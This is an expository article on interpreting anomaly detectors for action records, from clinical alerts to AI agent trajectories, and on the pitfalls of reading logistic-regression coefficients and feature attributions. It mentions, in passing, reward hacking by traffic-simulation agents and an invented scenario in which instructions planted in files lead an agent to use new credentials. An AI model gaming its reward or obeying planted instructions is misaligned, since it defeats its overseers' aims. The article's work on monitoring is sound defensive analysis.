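# Interpreting logistic regression and neural network detectors of anomalous actions: feature attribution and its pitfalls

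## How a detector flags an unusual action

An anomaly detector for actions is a program that checks a record of decisions and flags those that look wrong. The decisions may be a doctor's orders for a patient, the transactions on a bank account, or the tool calls of an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software). These decisions are sequential, meaning each one affects the situations in which later ones are made. The recorded sequence of situations, actions and results is called a trajectory. The detector raises an alert when its output for an action passes a fixed threshold, and a person then usually has to work out whether anything is wrong.

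Whoever reviews an alert wants to know why it came up. Some detectors are logistic regressions, which multiply each input by a fixed number, the coefficient, and add up the results. Others are neural networks, whose calculations are too complex to interpret directly, so researchers use attribution methods that give each input a number for its share in the output. It is hard to say whether coefficients and attributions are reasons, and for what, even though they look like reasons. The first difficulty is defining "unusual".

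### Unusual for the situation

Whether an action is unusual usually depends on its context, meaning the relevant facts available at the time. *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting* (Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues, 2010) describes a heart-surgery patient who has had heparin, a drug against clotting, for six days. The patient's platelet count has dropped below 100 and is still dropping. This can be a life-threatening reaction to the drug, and doctors would typically order a special blood test to confirm it unless something else explains the drop. Nobody ordered the test for this patient. That omission would be ordinary in most patients, but it is anomalous here because of the falling platelet count and the six days of heparin.

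Much anomaly detection does not consider whether an action is unusual for the situation in which it was taken. The researchers behind the University of Pittsburgh's *Outlier-based clinical monitoring and alerting* project point out on its page that existing methods tend to flag whatever is rare overall, such as a patient with a rare disease. They wanted to find unusual decisions among patients with the same or a similar condition. A similar gap exists for AI systems. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) built a detector for agents that play Atari games. It flags abnormal screens, which may be noisy, altered by an attacker or from a different game. This is useful, but an agent may still respond sensibly to an abnormal screen, and it can also act foolishly when the screen is familiar.

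Detectors that examine actions do one of three tasks. Some estimate how probable each action is in its context and flag the improbable ones, which requires only a record of past practice. Others are classifiers trained on examples labelled normal or anomalous. A third group compares an agent's whole policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in every situation, with a policy that people already trust. So "anomalous" can mean rare in its context, similar to the examples labelled anomalous, or different from the trusted policy. Something can be anomalous in any of these senses without being wrong, and a good result on one task is weak evidence of how a detector would do on the others.

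### Orders that past practice makes improbable

The Pittsburgh detector flags improbable actions. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013) took the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients from a large teaching hospital and split each record at 8 a.m. every day. They turned the coded entries up to that time into 9,282 features, which are numbers that describe the patient's situation, such as the latest platelet count, how steeply it was falling, and the time since the first order for heparin.

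For each of 335 laboratory tests and 407 drugs the researchers then fitted separate models to patients from 2002 to 2004. A model uses at most 15 groups of features and estimates P(action | patient state), the probability that doctors with such a patient would take that action within the next 24 hours. The anomaly score follows directly:

anomaly score = 1 − P(action | patient state)

If doctors order a test for 95 out of 100 such patients, leaving it out has a probability of 5% and an anomaly score of 0.95. The models were linear support vector machines, which add up weighted features as logistic regression does. The researchers turned the sums into probabilities in a separate step.

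Hauskrecht and colleagues used two filters to reduce the number of alerts. First, they discarded every model with an AUC below 0.68, which removed 138 of the 335 models for omitted tests. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) Second, they scored each action against the patient's state before it and again against the state at the next morning's cut, and kept the lower score. An omission that looks odd on Monday therefore raises no alert if Tuesday's results make it sensible.

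To evaluate the alerts, the researchers selected 222 from patients treated in 2005 and 2006 and had three physicians from a panel of 15 review each one. At least two of the three judged the alert useful in 121 cases (55%). This share rose with the strength of the alert, from 25% in the weakest band to 66% in the strongest. It was also higher for omitted tests (66%) than for omitted drugs (40%). The alert score distinguished useful alerts from useless ones with an AUC of only 0.64. The physicians' judgments were an imperfect standard, since pairs of reviewers agreed on usefulness between 59% and 80% of the time, depending on the pair.

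These rates support the idea that rare decisions are mistaken often enough to be worth reviewing, but they can't be used to predict the rates on a working ward. The researchers deliberately favoured strong alerts and patients with several alerts, and they used old records, so the rates don't reflect how clinicians respond when they are tired of alerts or busy with other work.

One false alert concerned a patient two days out of heart surgery. Such a patient would normally be on heparin, but this one was not, and the system recommended continuing it. The patient had gone back to the operating theatre for persistent bleeding, which heparin makes worse. The doctors had recorded the bleeding as free text in their progress notes, but the system used only coded entries. Other false alerts also arose from missing context. Because each drug had its own model, a doctor who substituted an equivalent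 drug could appear to have forgotten the usual one.

### Policies and trajectories of AI agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduced Polynomaly, an early benchmark for detectors that compare an agent with a trusted policy. The paper studies reward hacking, in which an agent trained on an imperfect measure of success scores well on the measure but does badly at what it was meant to capture. One traffic simulation rewarded high average speed as a stand-in for short journeys. Agents with larger networks learned to keep merging cars stopped on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway never had to slow down.

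The trusted policy in Polynomaly is one that people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. The detector has to classify other policies as acceptable or problematic. Pan and colleagues ran an unknown policy and, at regular steps, compared the probabilities that the two policies gave to each action in the current situation. They measured each difference with a standard distance between probability distributions and used the mean or range of these distances over the run as the unknown policy's anomaly score.

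Each of the three baseline detectors fell below an AUC of 60% on at least one of the five tasks. In a simulated epidemic, the mean of one distance measure reached 59.5% and the range of the same distances reached 88.1%, but on one of the traffic tasks the mean did better, with 74.6% against 57.1%. With only 10 to 23 policies per task, these figures are rough, but they suggest that how a detector summarizes a run matters as much as how it measures each step. Because the detectors measure distance from a trusted policy, they can also flag a policy that is better than the trusted one. They also score each policy as a whole, so they don't show a reviewer which actions were unusual.

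Detectors that judge single trajectories of language-model agents face the same problem of summarizing a run. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) first tried the obvious approach, which turns each step into an embedding (a list of a few hundred numbers that represents the meaning of a text), averages the embeddings over the trajectory, and passes the average to a standard outlier detector. The best of these detectors reached an F1 of 0.69. F1 combines precision, the share of alerts that are correct, with recall, the share of anomalies that raise an alert. Recall was the lower of the two, at 0.57.

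Advani's explanation is that averaging dilutes an anomalous step. In a trajectory of ten steps, one out-of-place step moves the average by only a tenth of its own deviation, and the ordinary variation between good trajectories can easily be larger than that. Averaging also discards the order of the steps. Trajectory Guard reads the steps in order with a recurrent neural network, which is trained on two objectives at once. The first pulls the network's summary of a trajectory towards its intended task and away from other tasks. The second trains the network to reconstruct the steps from the summary, which it does poorly when the sequence is malformed. The detector reached an F1 of 0.82 with the task objective alone, 0.75 with reconstruction alone, and 0.92 with both.

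This detector does much better than the ones that average, but they differ in several other ways too, so the averaging may not explain the whole gap. The test is also easy in some respects, because GPT-5 made the anomalies by inserting one to three wrong steps into good trajectories. Advani added two outside collections of real failures and found recalls of 0.86 and 0.92, but those collections contain no normal trajectories, so they can't be used to measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would have a recall of 1.00. F1 falls from 0.96 on trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 on those of eleven or more, because the network has to compress a trajectory of any length into 128 numbers.

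An alert on a forty-step trajectory is of limited use if the reviewer still has to find the bad step. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the task as giving both a verdict and the number of the first faulty step, so that the agent can go back to the point before it and try again. To create labelled training examples, the researchers took sound trajectories, changed one step in each, and had a language model continue from there. Some changes make the task fail, some add loops and detours, and some have the agent continue with a task that is impossible or already finished. Because the researchers chose which step to change, they did not have to label it separately. The resulting dataset holds 63,484 trajectories, exactly half of them anomalous.

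A four-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on most of this data, reached a macro-F1 of 81.8% on the rest (the F1 averaged over the normal and anomalous classes). It located the fault in 53.75% of cases, while untuned models stayed below 10%. Those untuned models had at most eight billion parameters, so the gap is little evidence of how the largest current models would do. Liu and colleagues counted a fault as located only if the model gave the right step number and its description of the error also matched. They added the second condition because models could score around 71.5% on the step number while often guessing the position without identifying the fault. When they left one domain out of the training data, macro-F1 on that domain barely changed (83.1% against 83.8% with full training), but exact location dropped from 52.5% to 38.3%. The step number is an output the model was trained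 to produce, not an attribution to steps computed afterwards from a detector's score.

### From features to an alert

Logistic regression is the plainest of the classifiers that produce such alerts. It computes a score from the features x₁ to xₙ:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The numbers w₁ to wₙ are the coefficients, and b, the intercept, is the score when every feature is zero. Fitting the model means searching for the values that make the labels in the training data as probable as possible. The score can be any number, positive or negative, and the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, converts it into a probability between 0 and 1:

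probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The score is called the log-odds because it is the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the action is anomalous. A score of 0 corresponds to even odds, or a probability of 50%.

Take an invented example. An AI agent edits a company's files, and a logistic regression, fitted to labelled past actions, checks each of its actions with this formula:

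score = −6 + 0.5 × (files touched in the last five steps) − 0.5 × (files the task covers) + 2 × (new credential used, 0 or 1)

A credential is a password or key that gives access to a system. The last feature is 1 if the agent has used a new credential and 0 otherwise. The table shows a typical action and one that raises an alert.

| Invented example | Coefficient | Typical action | Flagged action |
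|---|---|---|---|
| Files touched in the last five steps | 0.5 | 10 | 24 |
| Files the task covers | −0.5 | 10 | 12 |
| New credential used | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | −6 | 2 |
| Probability of an anomaly | | 0.25% | 88% |

The company has set the threshold at a probability above 50%, which is the same as a score above 0. The typical action scores far below that. The flagged action exceeds the threshold, with a score of −6 + 12 − 6 + 2 = 2. This invented formula accounts for context through the number of files the task covers. If an agent touches 24 files on a task that covers 24, with no new credential, the score is back to −6 and the detector raises no alert.

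A small neural network puts a layer of intermediate quantities, the hidden units, between the features and the score. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the features and then bends it, commonly by replacing negative values with zero:

hidden unit = max(0, a + u₁x₁ + … + uₙxₙ)

The score is a weighted sum of the hidden units, and the sigmoid does the rest as before. The bend makes all the difference to a reader. In the invented logistic regression one more file touched adds 0.5 to the score whatever else is going on. A network could contain a unit that stays at zero until the agent touches more files than the task covers, and then one more file adds nothing in one situation and a good deal in another. No single number in the network then plays the role of the coefficient. (The features need not describe recorded steps, either: activation probes are small classifiers, often logistic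 regressions, that take an AI model's internal activations as their inputs.)

Logistic regression can come close to the accuracy of more complex models. *NLLog* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) compared five classifiers on logs from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer, split into 100-line windows, about 10% of them anomalous. Logistic regression caught 92.5% of the anomalous windows and falsely flagged 0.42% of the normal ones. The best classifier, LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, caught 95.9% and falsely flagged 0.06%. Their F1 scores were 94.3% and 97.7%, respectively.

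The choice of features can matter more than the choice of classifier. Ndichu and colleagues also gave logistic regression plain word weights as features, so that each coefficient belongs to a word. On the supercomputer logs, it reached an F1 of 81.6% with the raw log messages and 91.9% after a program rewrote them as readable sentences. On a second set of logs, from a distributed file system, the same rewriting lowered F1 from 94.3% to 84.7%. Log windows are not quite decisions in context, and these word weights ignore the order of events, but the results give no reason to dismiss logistic regression as too simple for practical use.

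The false-alarm rates deserve more attention than the F1 scores, because one window in ten is anomalous in the benchmark, far more than most people monitoring actions would expect. If only one window in 1,000 were anomalous, a million windows would contain 1,000 anomalies and 999,000 normal windows. With the same recall of 92.5% and false-alarm rate of 0.42%, the logistic regression would catch 925 anomalies and raise about 4,196 false alerts. Its precision would be 925 / (925 + 4,196), or 18%, down from 96% on the original logs, because there are many more normal windows for each anomaly. The same calculation for LightGBM gives about 62%, so a three-point difference in precision on the benchmark grows to more than forty points. The LightGBM figure is uncertain, since its false-alarm rate of 0.06% corresponds to only about five false alerts in the test data. A higher threshold would raise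 precision but lower recall.

Scores on balanced test sets like those for Trajectory Guard and TrajAD need the same correction before anyone reads them as the share of alerts worth investigating. The 88% in the invented example also needs it, unless anomalies are about as common in use as they were in the data used to fit the coefficients.

### Three questions about one alert

Someone who opens the invented alert and asks "why?" may mean any of three things.

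The logistic regression formula shows exactly how the detector computed its score. The 24 files added 12, the new credential added 2, and the size of the task and the intercept each subtracted 6. A neural network's arithmetic is just as definite, but it can't be written down briefly, so attribution methods try to summarize it.

To find out which features are associated with anomalies in the data, a person has to examine the labelled actions, for instance by comparing how often actions with and without a new credential were anomalous. The coefficient of 2 does not measure that difference, because it was fitted jointly with the coefficients of all the other features.

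The formula does not include the cause of the action. The agent may have misread its instructions, a file may have contained text that redirected it, or the task may really have required twelve more files and a new key. The trajectory may hold clues, but running the agent again with the suspected cause removed would give a firmer answer.

In the heparin case, the model computed a low probability that the patient would go without the drug. The association behind this estimate was sound, because patients normally receive heparin two days after heart surgery. The doctors withheld it because the patient was bleeding. Bleeding was not one of the model's features, so no interpretation of the model, however accurate, could have revealed that reason.

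## What a logistic regression coefficient means

A feature's coefficient is the change in the score when that feature rises by one unit and every other feature in the model stays the same. The score is the log-odds of an anomaly. In the invented example, the new-credential feature has a coefficient of 2, so if two actions touch the same number of files on tasks of equal size and only one involves a new credential, that action's log-odds are 2 higher. People usually misread coefficients because they forget part of this definition.

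### Odds and probabilities

Log-odds are hard to picture, so people usually convert coefficients into odds ratios. The odds are e^score, and adding w to the score therefore multiplies the odds by e^w, whatever the score was before:

e^(score + w) = e^score × e^w

The factor e^w is the odds ratio. A new credential multiplies the odds of an anomaly by e², or about 7.4. One more file touched multiplies them by about 1.65, and ten more files multiply them by 148.

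The odds ratio is the same for every action, but the change in probability is not:

| Invented example | Odds without new credential | Odds with it | Probability without | Probability with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical action | 1 to 403 | 1 to 55 | 0.25% | 1.8% | 1.6 points |
| Flagged action | 1 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 50% | 88% | 38 points |

Many readers mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities, as Mood (2010) warns in *Logistic Regression*. The mistake does little harm for the typical action, because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when both are small. The typical action's probability rises about sevenfold, but the flagged action's rises only by a factor of 1.8.

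A small change in a feature with coefficient w changes the probability p by roughly w × p(1 − p) per unit. This effect is largest at p = 50%, where it equals a quarter of the coefficient. One more file touched therefore adds about 12 percentage points to the probability of an action on the threshold, and about a tenth of a point to that of a typical action. Because the effect in percentage points depends on the action, anyone reporting it has to specify which action they mean.

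### Units and spread

A coefficient's size depends on the unit of its feature, so a larger coefficient doesn't necessarily mean a more important feature. The coefficient on a new credential (2) is four times the coefficient on files touched (0.5), but if the company counted files in tens, the coefficient on files would be 5 and every prediction would stay the same. One remedy is to choose units that correspond to a meaningful difference. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) measures age in decades and smoking in packs a day, because years and single cigarettes can make an important coefficient look tiny.

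A more mechanical remedy is to standardise, which means dividing each feature by its standard deviation before fitting. This multiplies each coefficient by that feature's standard deviation. Suppose the number of files touched has a standard deviation of 8 and 1% of actions use a new credential, which gives that feature a standard deviation of about 0.1. The standardised coefficients are then 4 for files and 0.2 for the credential, which reverses their ranking. If 10% of actions used a new credential, its standardised coefficient would be 0.6, although the detector would score each action the same way.

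A standardised coefficient depends on both the feature's weight in the detector and how much the feature varies in the sample. Standardised coefficients help show which features separate actions across the whole record, but they are a poor guide to a single alert, because a feature that is rarely present can have a small standardised coefficient and still account for the alert.

### Features that move together

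A coefficient describes how the model's output changes when one feature changes and the others stay the same, but real actions may never differ in that way. Suppose the company already counts the files touched in the last five steps and adds a count for the last six. The coefficient on the five-step count now describes what happens when that count rises and the six-step count doesn't. This is possible only if the earliest of the six steps touched correspondingly fewer files that the later five didn't, and the five-step count can never exceed the six-step count. The training data may contain hardly any pairs of actions that differ like this.

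The data then also do little to fix the two coefficients. Where the counts nearly agree, coefficients of 0.5 and 0 give nearly the same scores as 0.25 and 0.25, or as 3 and −2.5. Someone who saw only the last pair might conclude that touching many files over six steps is reassuring. (A negative coefficient can also do useful work, as with a suppressor, so the sign alone doesn't reveal which has happened.)

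Most software for logistic regression can add a penalty on large coefficients, and the type of penalty affects how weight is divided among similar features. An L2 penalty, or ridge, adds up the squares of the coefficients. If two identical features have a total weight of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5² = 0.25 when one feature has all the weight and 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 when the weight is split equally, so ridge splits it equally. An L1 penalty, or lasso, adds up the absolute values, which come to 0.5 either way. According to *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010), the lasso is somewhat indifferent between very similar features and tends to pick one and ignore the rest.

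A zero coefficient from the lasso is therefore weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant. Friedman and colleagues illustrate this with leukaemia data on 3,571 genes from 72 samples. The lasso can give non-zero coefficients to at most 72 genes, the number of samples, while ridge gives them to all 3,571. Both penalties also depend on the features' units. Counting files in tens instead of ones makes the coefficient needed for the same predictions ten times as large, which raises its penalty. Analysts therefore usually standardise features first.

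Accuracy does little to help choose between these readings. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* reports simulations with seven features, four of which were strongly correlated and had real effects. With only three events per feature, the lasso could keep a random subset of those four. Its median AUC was still 0.868, compared with 0.872 for ridge and 0.862 with no penalty.

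Reading the sum of the coefficients of near-duplicate features is safer than reading each one separately, because the data determine the sum much more precisely. This works for five-step and six-step counts. It works less well for features that overlap only partly, such as files touched and files the task covers, because the sum has no obvious meaning and the analyst has to decide which features belong in the group. Whether a ranking of features survives retraining has to be tested.

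### Leaving out an unrelated feature

Leaving a feature out of a logistic regression systematically changes the other features' coefficients even when it is unrelated to those features, which doesn't happen in linear regression. Suppose the company stages a security exercise in which anomalies are common. The agent works with clean files in half of the actions and with files that contain planted instructions in the other half. New credentials are equally common in both halves. Without a new credential, the log-odds of an anomaly are −3 with clean files and +1 with planted instructions, and a new credential adds 2 in each case.

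| Invented exercise | Clean files | Planted instructions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without new credential | 4.7% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Probability with new credential | 26.9% | 95.3% | 61.1% |
| Log-odds without | −3 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Log-odds with | −1 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Coefficient on new credential | 2 | 2 | 0.90 |

A detector with no feature for planted instructions can only learn the last column. The probabilities in that column are plain averages of the two halves, and converting them back into log-odds gives a coefficient of 0.90. The odds ratio falls from 7.4 to 2.5, even though the credential has the same effect in both halves and is unrelated to the missing feature. This is called non-collapsibility, which means that the odds ratio for the whole is not an average of the odds ratios for the parts.

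The coefficient shrinks because the sigmoid is curved. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) traces how an odds ratio changes a probability. In the exercise, a new credential turns a probability p into 7.4p / (1 + 6.4p), a curve that flattens as p grows. This formula would raise the average of 38.9% to about 82%. But the credential changes 4.7% and 73.1% separately, and the second can't rise much further, so the average only reaches 61.1%. In a more extreme example from the 2020 paper, a background feature varies evenly between −10 and 10 on the log-odds scale, and averaging over it shrinks an odds ratio of 10 to about 1.6. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) uses a two-group calculation like the one in the exercise to show that the shrinkage grows with the gap between the groups. If the log-odds in the exercise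 were −3 and −1, the coefficient would fall only to 1.67.

Mood reaches the same result from another direction. She pictures a hidden propensity that the features push up or down, with random noise on top. Logistic regression always sets the variance of the noise to 3.29, whatever it really is. When a model omits a feature, the variation it caused joins the noise, and since the model can't stretch the noise, it shrinks the coefficients instead. For an omitted feature z with coefficient v, unrelated to the rest, she gives the approximation

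fitted coefficient ≈ true coefficient × √(3.29 / (3.29 + v² × variance of z))

In her simulations, with a true coefficient of 1 and a variance of 1, leaving out a feature with a coefficient of 0.5 gave an average estimate of 0.95. Leaving out a feature with a coefficient of 2 gave 0.61, somewhat below the 0.67 from the formula.

So it isn't safe to compare a coefficient between two models with different features. If the company adds a feature for planted instructions and the credential's coefficient rises from 0.90 to 2, both values are correct for their own sets of features, and the rise doesn't mean that the credential has become more suspicious. The same caution applies to one formula fitted to two agents, or to one agent in two different years, because the unmeasured influences may differ. Comparisons within one model are affected less. Mood notes that omitting unrelated influences doesn't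 change the signs of the coefficients or their relative sizes. If a coefficient falls towards zero after a feature is added, the two features must be related, because the change of scale can only push coefficients away from zero.

Mood's main remedy is to compare average changes in probability. In the exercise, a new credential adds 22 percentage points with clean files, 22 with planted instructions and 22 overall, so omitting the group doesn't change the average. In one of her artificial datasets, the coefficient rose from 0.63 to 1.01 when she included a second feature unrelated to the first, while the average effect on the probability barely changed (0.143 against 0.142). But an average hides the difference between a change of 1.6 points and one of 38, which matters to whoever reviews an alert. It also depends on the mix of actions in the data.

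This effect is usually small for rare anomalies, according to Pearce (2026) in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, because odds and probabilities are then almost the same and probabilities can be averaged across groups without this problem. In the invented example, if the log-odds in the two halves were −8 and −4, the coefficient would fall only from 2 to 1.95. Pearce cautions that the odds may still be high in some subgroup even when they are low overall, and detectors are meant to find such subgroups. Suppose that, without a new credential, 1% of actions have log-odds of +1 and the rest have −6, and that a new credential adds 2 to the log-odds in both groups. Fewer than 1% of the actions without a new credential are then anomalous, yet a model that can't distinguish the two groups gives the credential a coefficient of 1.05.

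### Few anomalies to learn from

Rarity also causes problems when the company fits the model. Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions are anomalous, and five of those 20 used a new credential, while none of the 980 normal actions did. Raising the credential's coefficient improves the model's fit to the five anomalies without worsening its fit to any other action, because no other action has the feature. The best-fitting value is therefore infinite. Statisticians call this separation, and it also arises when several features together divide normal from anomalous actions without error. Software typically stops at some large number, which depends more on its stopping rule than on how strongly a new credential indicates an anomaly.

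Firth's correction adds a penalty that keeps the coefficients finite. For a single yes-or-no feature, this is the same as adding half an action to each of the four counts. The odds ratio becomes (5.5 × 980.5) / (0.5 × 15.5), or about 696, and the coefficient is ln 696 ≈ 6.5. This estimate is usable but fragile. If one of the normal actions had used a new credential, the coefficient would be 5.4. The correction also raises predicted probabilities slightly when anomalies are rare, because half of the added actions count as anomalous.

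Without separation, ordinary logistic regression errs in the other direction. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, show that it tends to underestimate the probability of rare events, sometimes noticeably even with thousands of records. For a simple model with one feature whose coefficient is known to be 1, they approximate the error in the intercept as

(p̄ − 0.5) / (n × p̄ × (1 − p̄))

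where n is the number of records and p̄ the average probability of an event. For small p̄ this is close to −0.5 divided by the number of events. Twenty anomalies give an error of about −0.025 and two anomalies give −0.25, however many normal actions surround them. The formula fits the advice in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, where Allison (2012) argues that the problem is a small number of events, not a small share. He is worried by 20 events in 1,000 records but not by 2,000 in 100,000.

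Because normal actions are so plentiful, a company may keep all its anomalies but only one in 100 normal actions, chosen at random. This multiplies the odds of an anomaly by 100 for every combination of feature values, which adds ln 100 ≈ 4.6 to the log-odds. Because the increase is the same everywhere, it changes only the intercept, and the other coefficients, or slopes, keep their meaning.

The probabilities do not. An action that touches 10 files on a 10-file task with a new credential has a score of −4 in the invented formula, or a probability of 1.8%. With the intercept from the thinned data the score would be 0.6 and the probability 65%, enough for an alert. The remedy is to subtract 4.6 from the intercept. King and Zeng give the general rule, in which τ is the share of anomalies in real use and s their share in the training data:

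corrected intercept = fitted intercept − ln[((1 − τ) / τ) × (s / (1 − s))]

The rule can also greatly change the 88% for the flagged action. If the company had fitted its formula to equal numbers of normal and anomalous actions, but only one action in 1,000 were anomalous in use, the correction would be ln 999 ≈ 6.9 and the 88% would fall to 0.7%.

This works only if the selection depends on nothing but the label. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans. The patients also differ in having sought care and found the right specialist, and the coefficients would reflect those differences. For a detector, the equivalent mistake is to collect anomalies from live systems and normal actions from a quiet test system. *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011) states the exact condition.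 Selection leaves a feature's odds ratio unchanged if it is unrelated to that feature among actions with the same label and the same other features, or if it is unrelated to the label among actions with the same features.

Even random thinning can change the slopes if the formula is wrong, for instance if the model fits a straight line to log-odds that follow a curve. In that case, King and Zeng favour weighting the records back to their real proportions, although the usual standard errors for a weighted fit are badly off and need correcting. Thinning does not make non-collapsibility worse, because it leaves odds ratios as they were. So if anomalies are rare in every group in real use, Pearce's reassurance holds even when half the thinned records are anomalous.

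### Reading coefficients as causes

Medical papers often use their second table to list every coefficient from one regression. Westreich and Greenland coined the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading all of these as the same kind of effect. Their example is a regression of stroke on HIV infection, smoking and age. They assume that smoking affects the risk of HIV infection, that age affects both smoking and infection, and that there is no other confounding. The coefficient on HIV then describes the total effect of infection on the log-odds of a stroke. The coefficient on smoking leaves out any effect smoking has through HIV, because it compares people with the same HIV status. The coefficient on age leaves out any effect age has through smoking or HIV.

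If an unmeasured factor affects both smoking and stroke, the HIV coefficient is still sound, because adjusting for smoking and age blocks the factor's influence on it. The smoking coefficient becomes biased because it now partly reflects the hidden factor. Less obviously, the age coefficient becomes biased too, because age and the hidden factor become related among people who smoke the same amount, even if they are unrelated in the population. A regression can thus correctly estimate the effect it was built to estimate while every other coefficient in the table gives a biased estimate.

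The invented detector has the same difficulty. A new credential may open more folders and so lead the agent to touch more files. The coefficient of 2 excludes this indirect effect because it compares actions that touch the same number of files. If a new credential typically led to six more files, the indirect effect would add 6 × 0.5 = 3 to the score, for a total effect of 5. But planted instructions might lead the agent both to obtain a new credential and to do damage. Part of the 2 would then reflect the instructions, and banning new credentials would prevent fewer anomalies than the coefficient suggests.

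The detector can still raise good alerts, because that only requires the association to hold. The distinction between association and cause matters when the company wants to change something. Each causal question then needs a separate regression that includes the common causes of the feature and the anomaly but not the feature's own consequences. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that one regression can't do this for all features at once, because it makes the same adjustments for every feature. Choosing the right adjustments also requires knowing what causes what. The order of steps in a trajectory helps, since a later step can't cause an earlier one, but a count over the last five steps may include files touched both before and after the agent obtained the credential. Even with well-chosen features, the regression can't adjust for a cause that nobody recorded.

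### Steps from the same trajectory

Fitting multiplies the probabilities of all the labels together, which assumes that the observations are independent, as King and Zeng state. Actions in the same trajectory are not independent, because an agent that misreads its instructions at step 3 may still be acting on the misreading at step 40. Their features also overlap, since the count of files touched covers five steps and two consecutive actions share four of them.

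The coefficients may still describe the average association well, but ordinary standard errors are calculated as if the steps were independent, so they are usually too small. For a feature that is constant within a trajectory, such as the number of files the task covers, a common approximation is that the coefficient's true variance is 1 + (m − 1)r times the reported variance, where m is the number of steps per trajectory and r is the correlation between the residuals of any two steps in the same trajectory. In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 trajectories with 40 steps each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 8.8. The standard error should then be about three times as large, and the 40,000 actions provide roughly as much information about the coefficient as 4,500 independent ones.

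Software can compute standard errors that allow for correlation between actions in the same trajectory, or the company can refit the model many times on random draws of whole trajectories and measure how much the coefficients vary. Both methods need many trajectories, especially ones that contain anomalous actions. If 200 anomalous actions come from only five trajectories, they provide an amount of information closer to that of five independent anomalies than 200.

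Another option is to give each trajectory its own intercept, which absorbs whatever its steps have in common. The coefficients then compare steps within one trajectory, and because of non-collapsibility they tend to be further from zero than coefficients from the pooled data. Task size is constant within a trajectory, so its coefficient can no longer be estimated separately from the intercepts.

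## Weight on a feature unrelated to the anomaly

A logistic regression can detect anomalies better by giving a large coefficient to a feature unrelated to them. In the invented example, suppose that the number of files an agent touches equals the task size (the number of files its task covers) plus an excess, which can be negative, and that anomalous actions differ from normal ones in their excess and their use of new credentials, but not in task size. Task size still has a coefficient of −0.5, equal in magnitude to the coefficient on files touched.

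The detector needs task size because the number of files touched is a noisy measure of the excess. The files touched have a standard deviation of 8, or a variance of 64. If 48 of that comes from task size and 16 from the excess, three quarters of the variation only reflects how large the tasks are. Subtracting task size removes this noise:

score = −6 + 0.5 × (task size + excess) − 0.5 × task size + 2 × (new credential)
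= −6 + 0.5 × excess + 2 × (new credential)

Without task size, the detector would have to treat most high counts as harmless. If task size and excess both follow bell curves, the coefficient on files touched would fall from 0.5 to roughly 0.1. Statisticians call a feature a suppressor if, like task size, it is unrelated to the anomaly but improves detection by removing noise from another feature.

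The coefficient of −0.5 means only that, among actions touching the same number of files, those on larger tasks are less suspicious. An agent that touches exactly the files its task covers gets a score of −6 whether the task covers 10 files or 40, and anomalies are equally common on both tasks. A reviewer who misreads the −0.5 as meaning that large tasks are safer might start dismissing alerts on them.

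Detectors that judge actions in context probably contain many suppressors, because context features often adjust what counts as usual. Unlike the one in this example, real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the anomaly. Large tasks, for instance, may give an agent more opportunities to go wrong.

### The argument against reading attributions as evidence

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) use suppressors to challenge feature attribution in general. They start from the reasons people want attributions: to check whether a model relies on sensible features, to discover unknown relationships, and to find out what to change to get a different outcome.

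They argue that each of these uses assumes that a feature marked as important is related to what the model predicts. A method has what they call the statistical association property if it gives a single feature a non-zero attribution (beyond what chance would produce) only when that feature is statistically associated with the target, which in the invented example is whether the action is anomalous. The property is only a minimum requirement, and a method that gave every feature zero would satisfy it.

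The next premise is that the best possible model may need features with no such association. Haufe and colleagues support it with two small classification problems. In the first, the target Z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and there are two features:

X₁ = Z + H₁
X₂ = H₂

H₁ and H₂ are correlated noise. X₂ contains no information about the target, but it contains information about the noise in X₁. If c is their correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of H₁ and H₂, the best linear classifier gives X₂ a weight of −c × s₁/s₂ for every unit of weight on X₁. The weight on X₂ is zero only if H₁ and H₂ are uncorrelated.

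In the second problem, X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the target and X₂ is unrelated to it. Adding the two features with equal weights gives exactly Y, with no noise left over. The output is then unrelated to X₂, even though X₂ has as much weight as X₁. The invented detector combines files touched and task size in the same way, apart from a sign.

The last premise is that popular attribution methods give such features non-zero values. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance, partial dependence plots, counterfactual explanations and both common versions of SHAP, among others. They conclude that these methods can't by themselves show that a model is sound, reveal which features are related to the target, or identify causes. The same is true of the coefficients of a simple linear model, which many people consider self-explanatory.

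In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally changes with age, so a good model may use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a high attribution for age could wrongly conclude that age affects the risk, or could reject a sound model for using an irrelevant feature. A high attribution also doesn't show whether the feature is a suppressor, like age here, or a shortcut, which is a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably in deployment.

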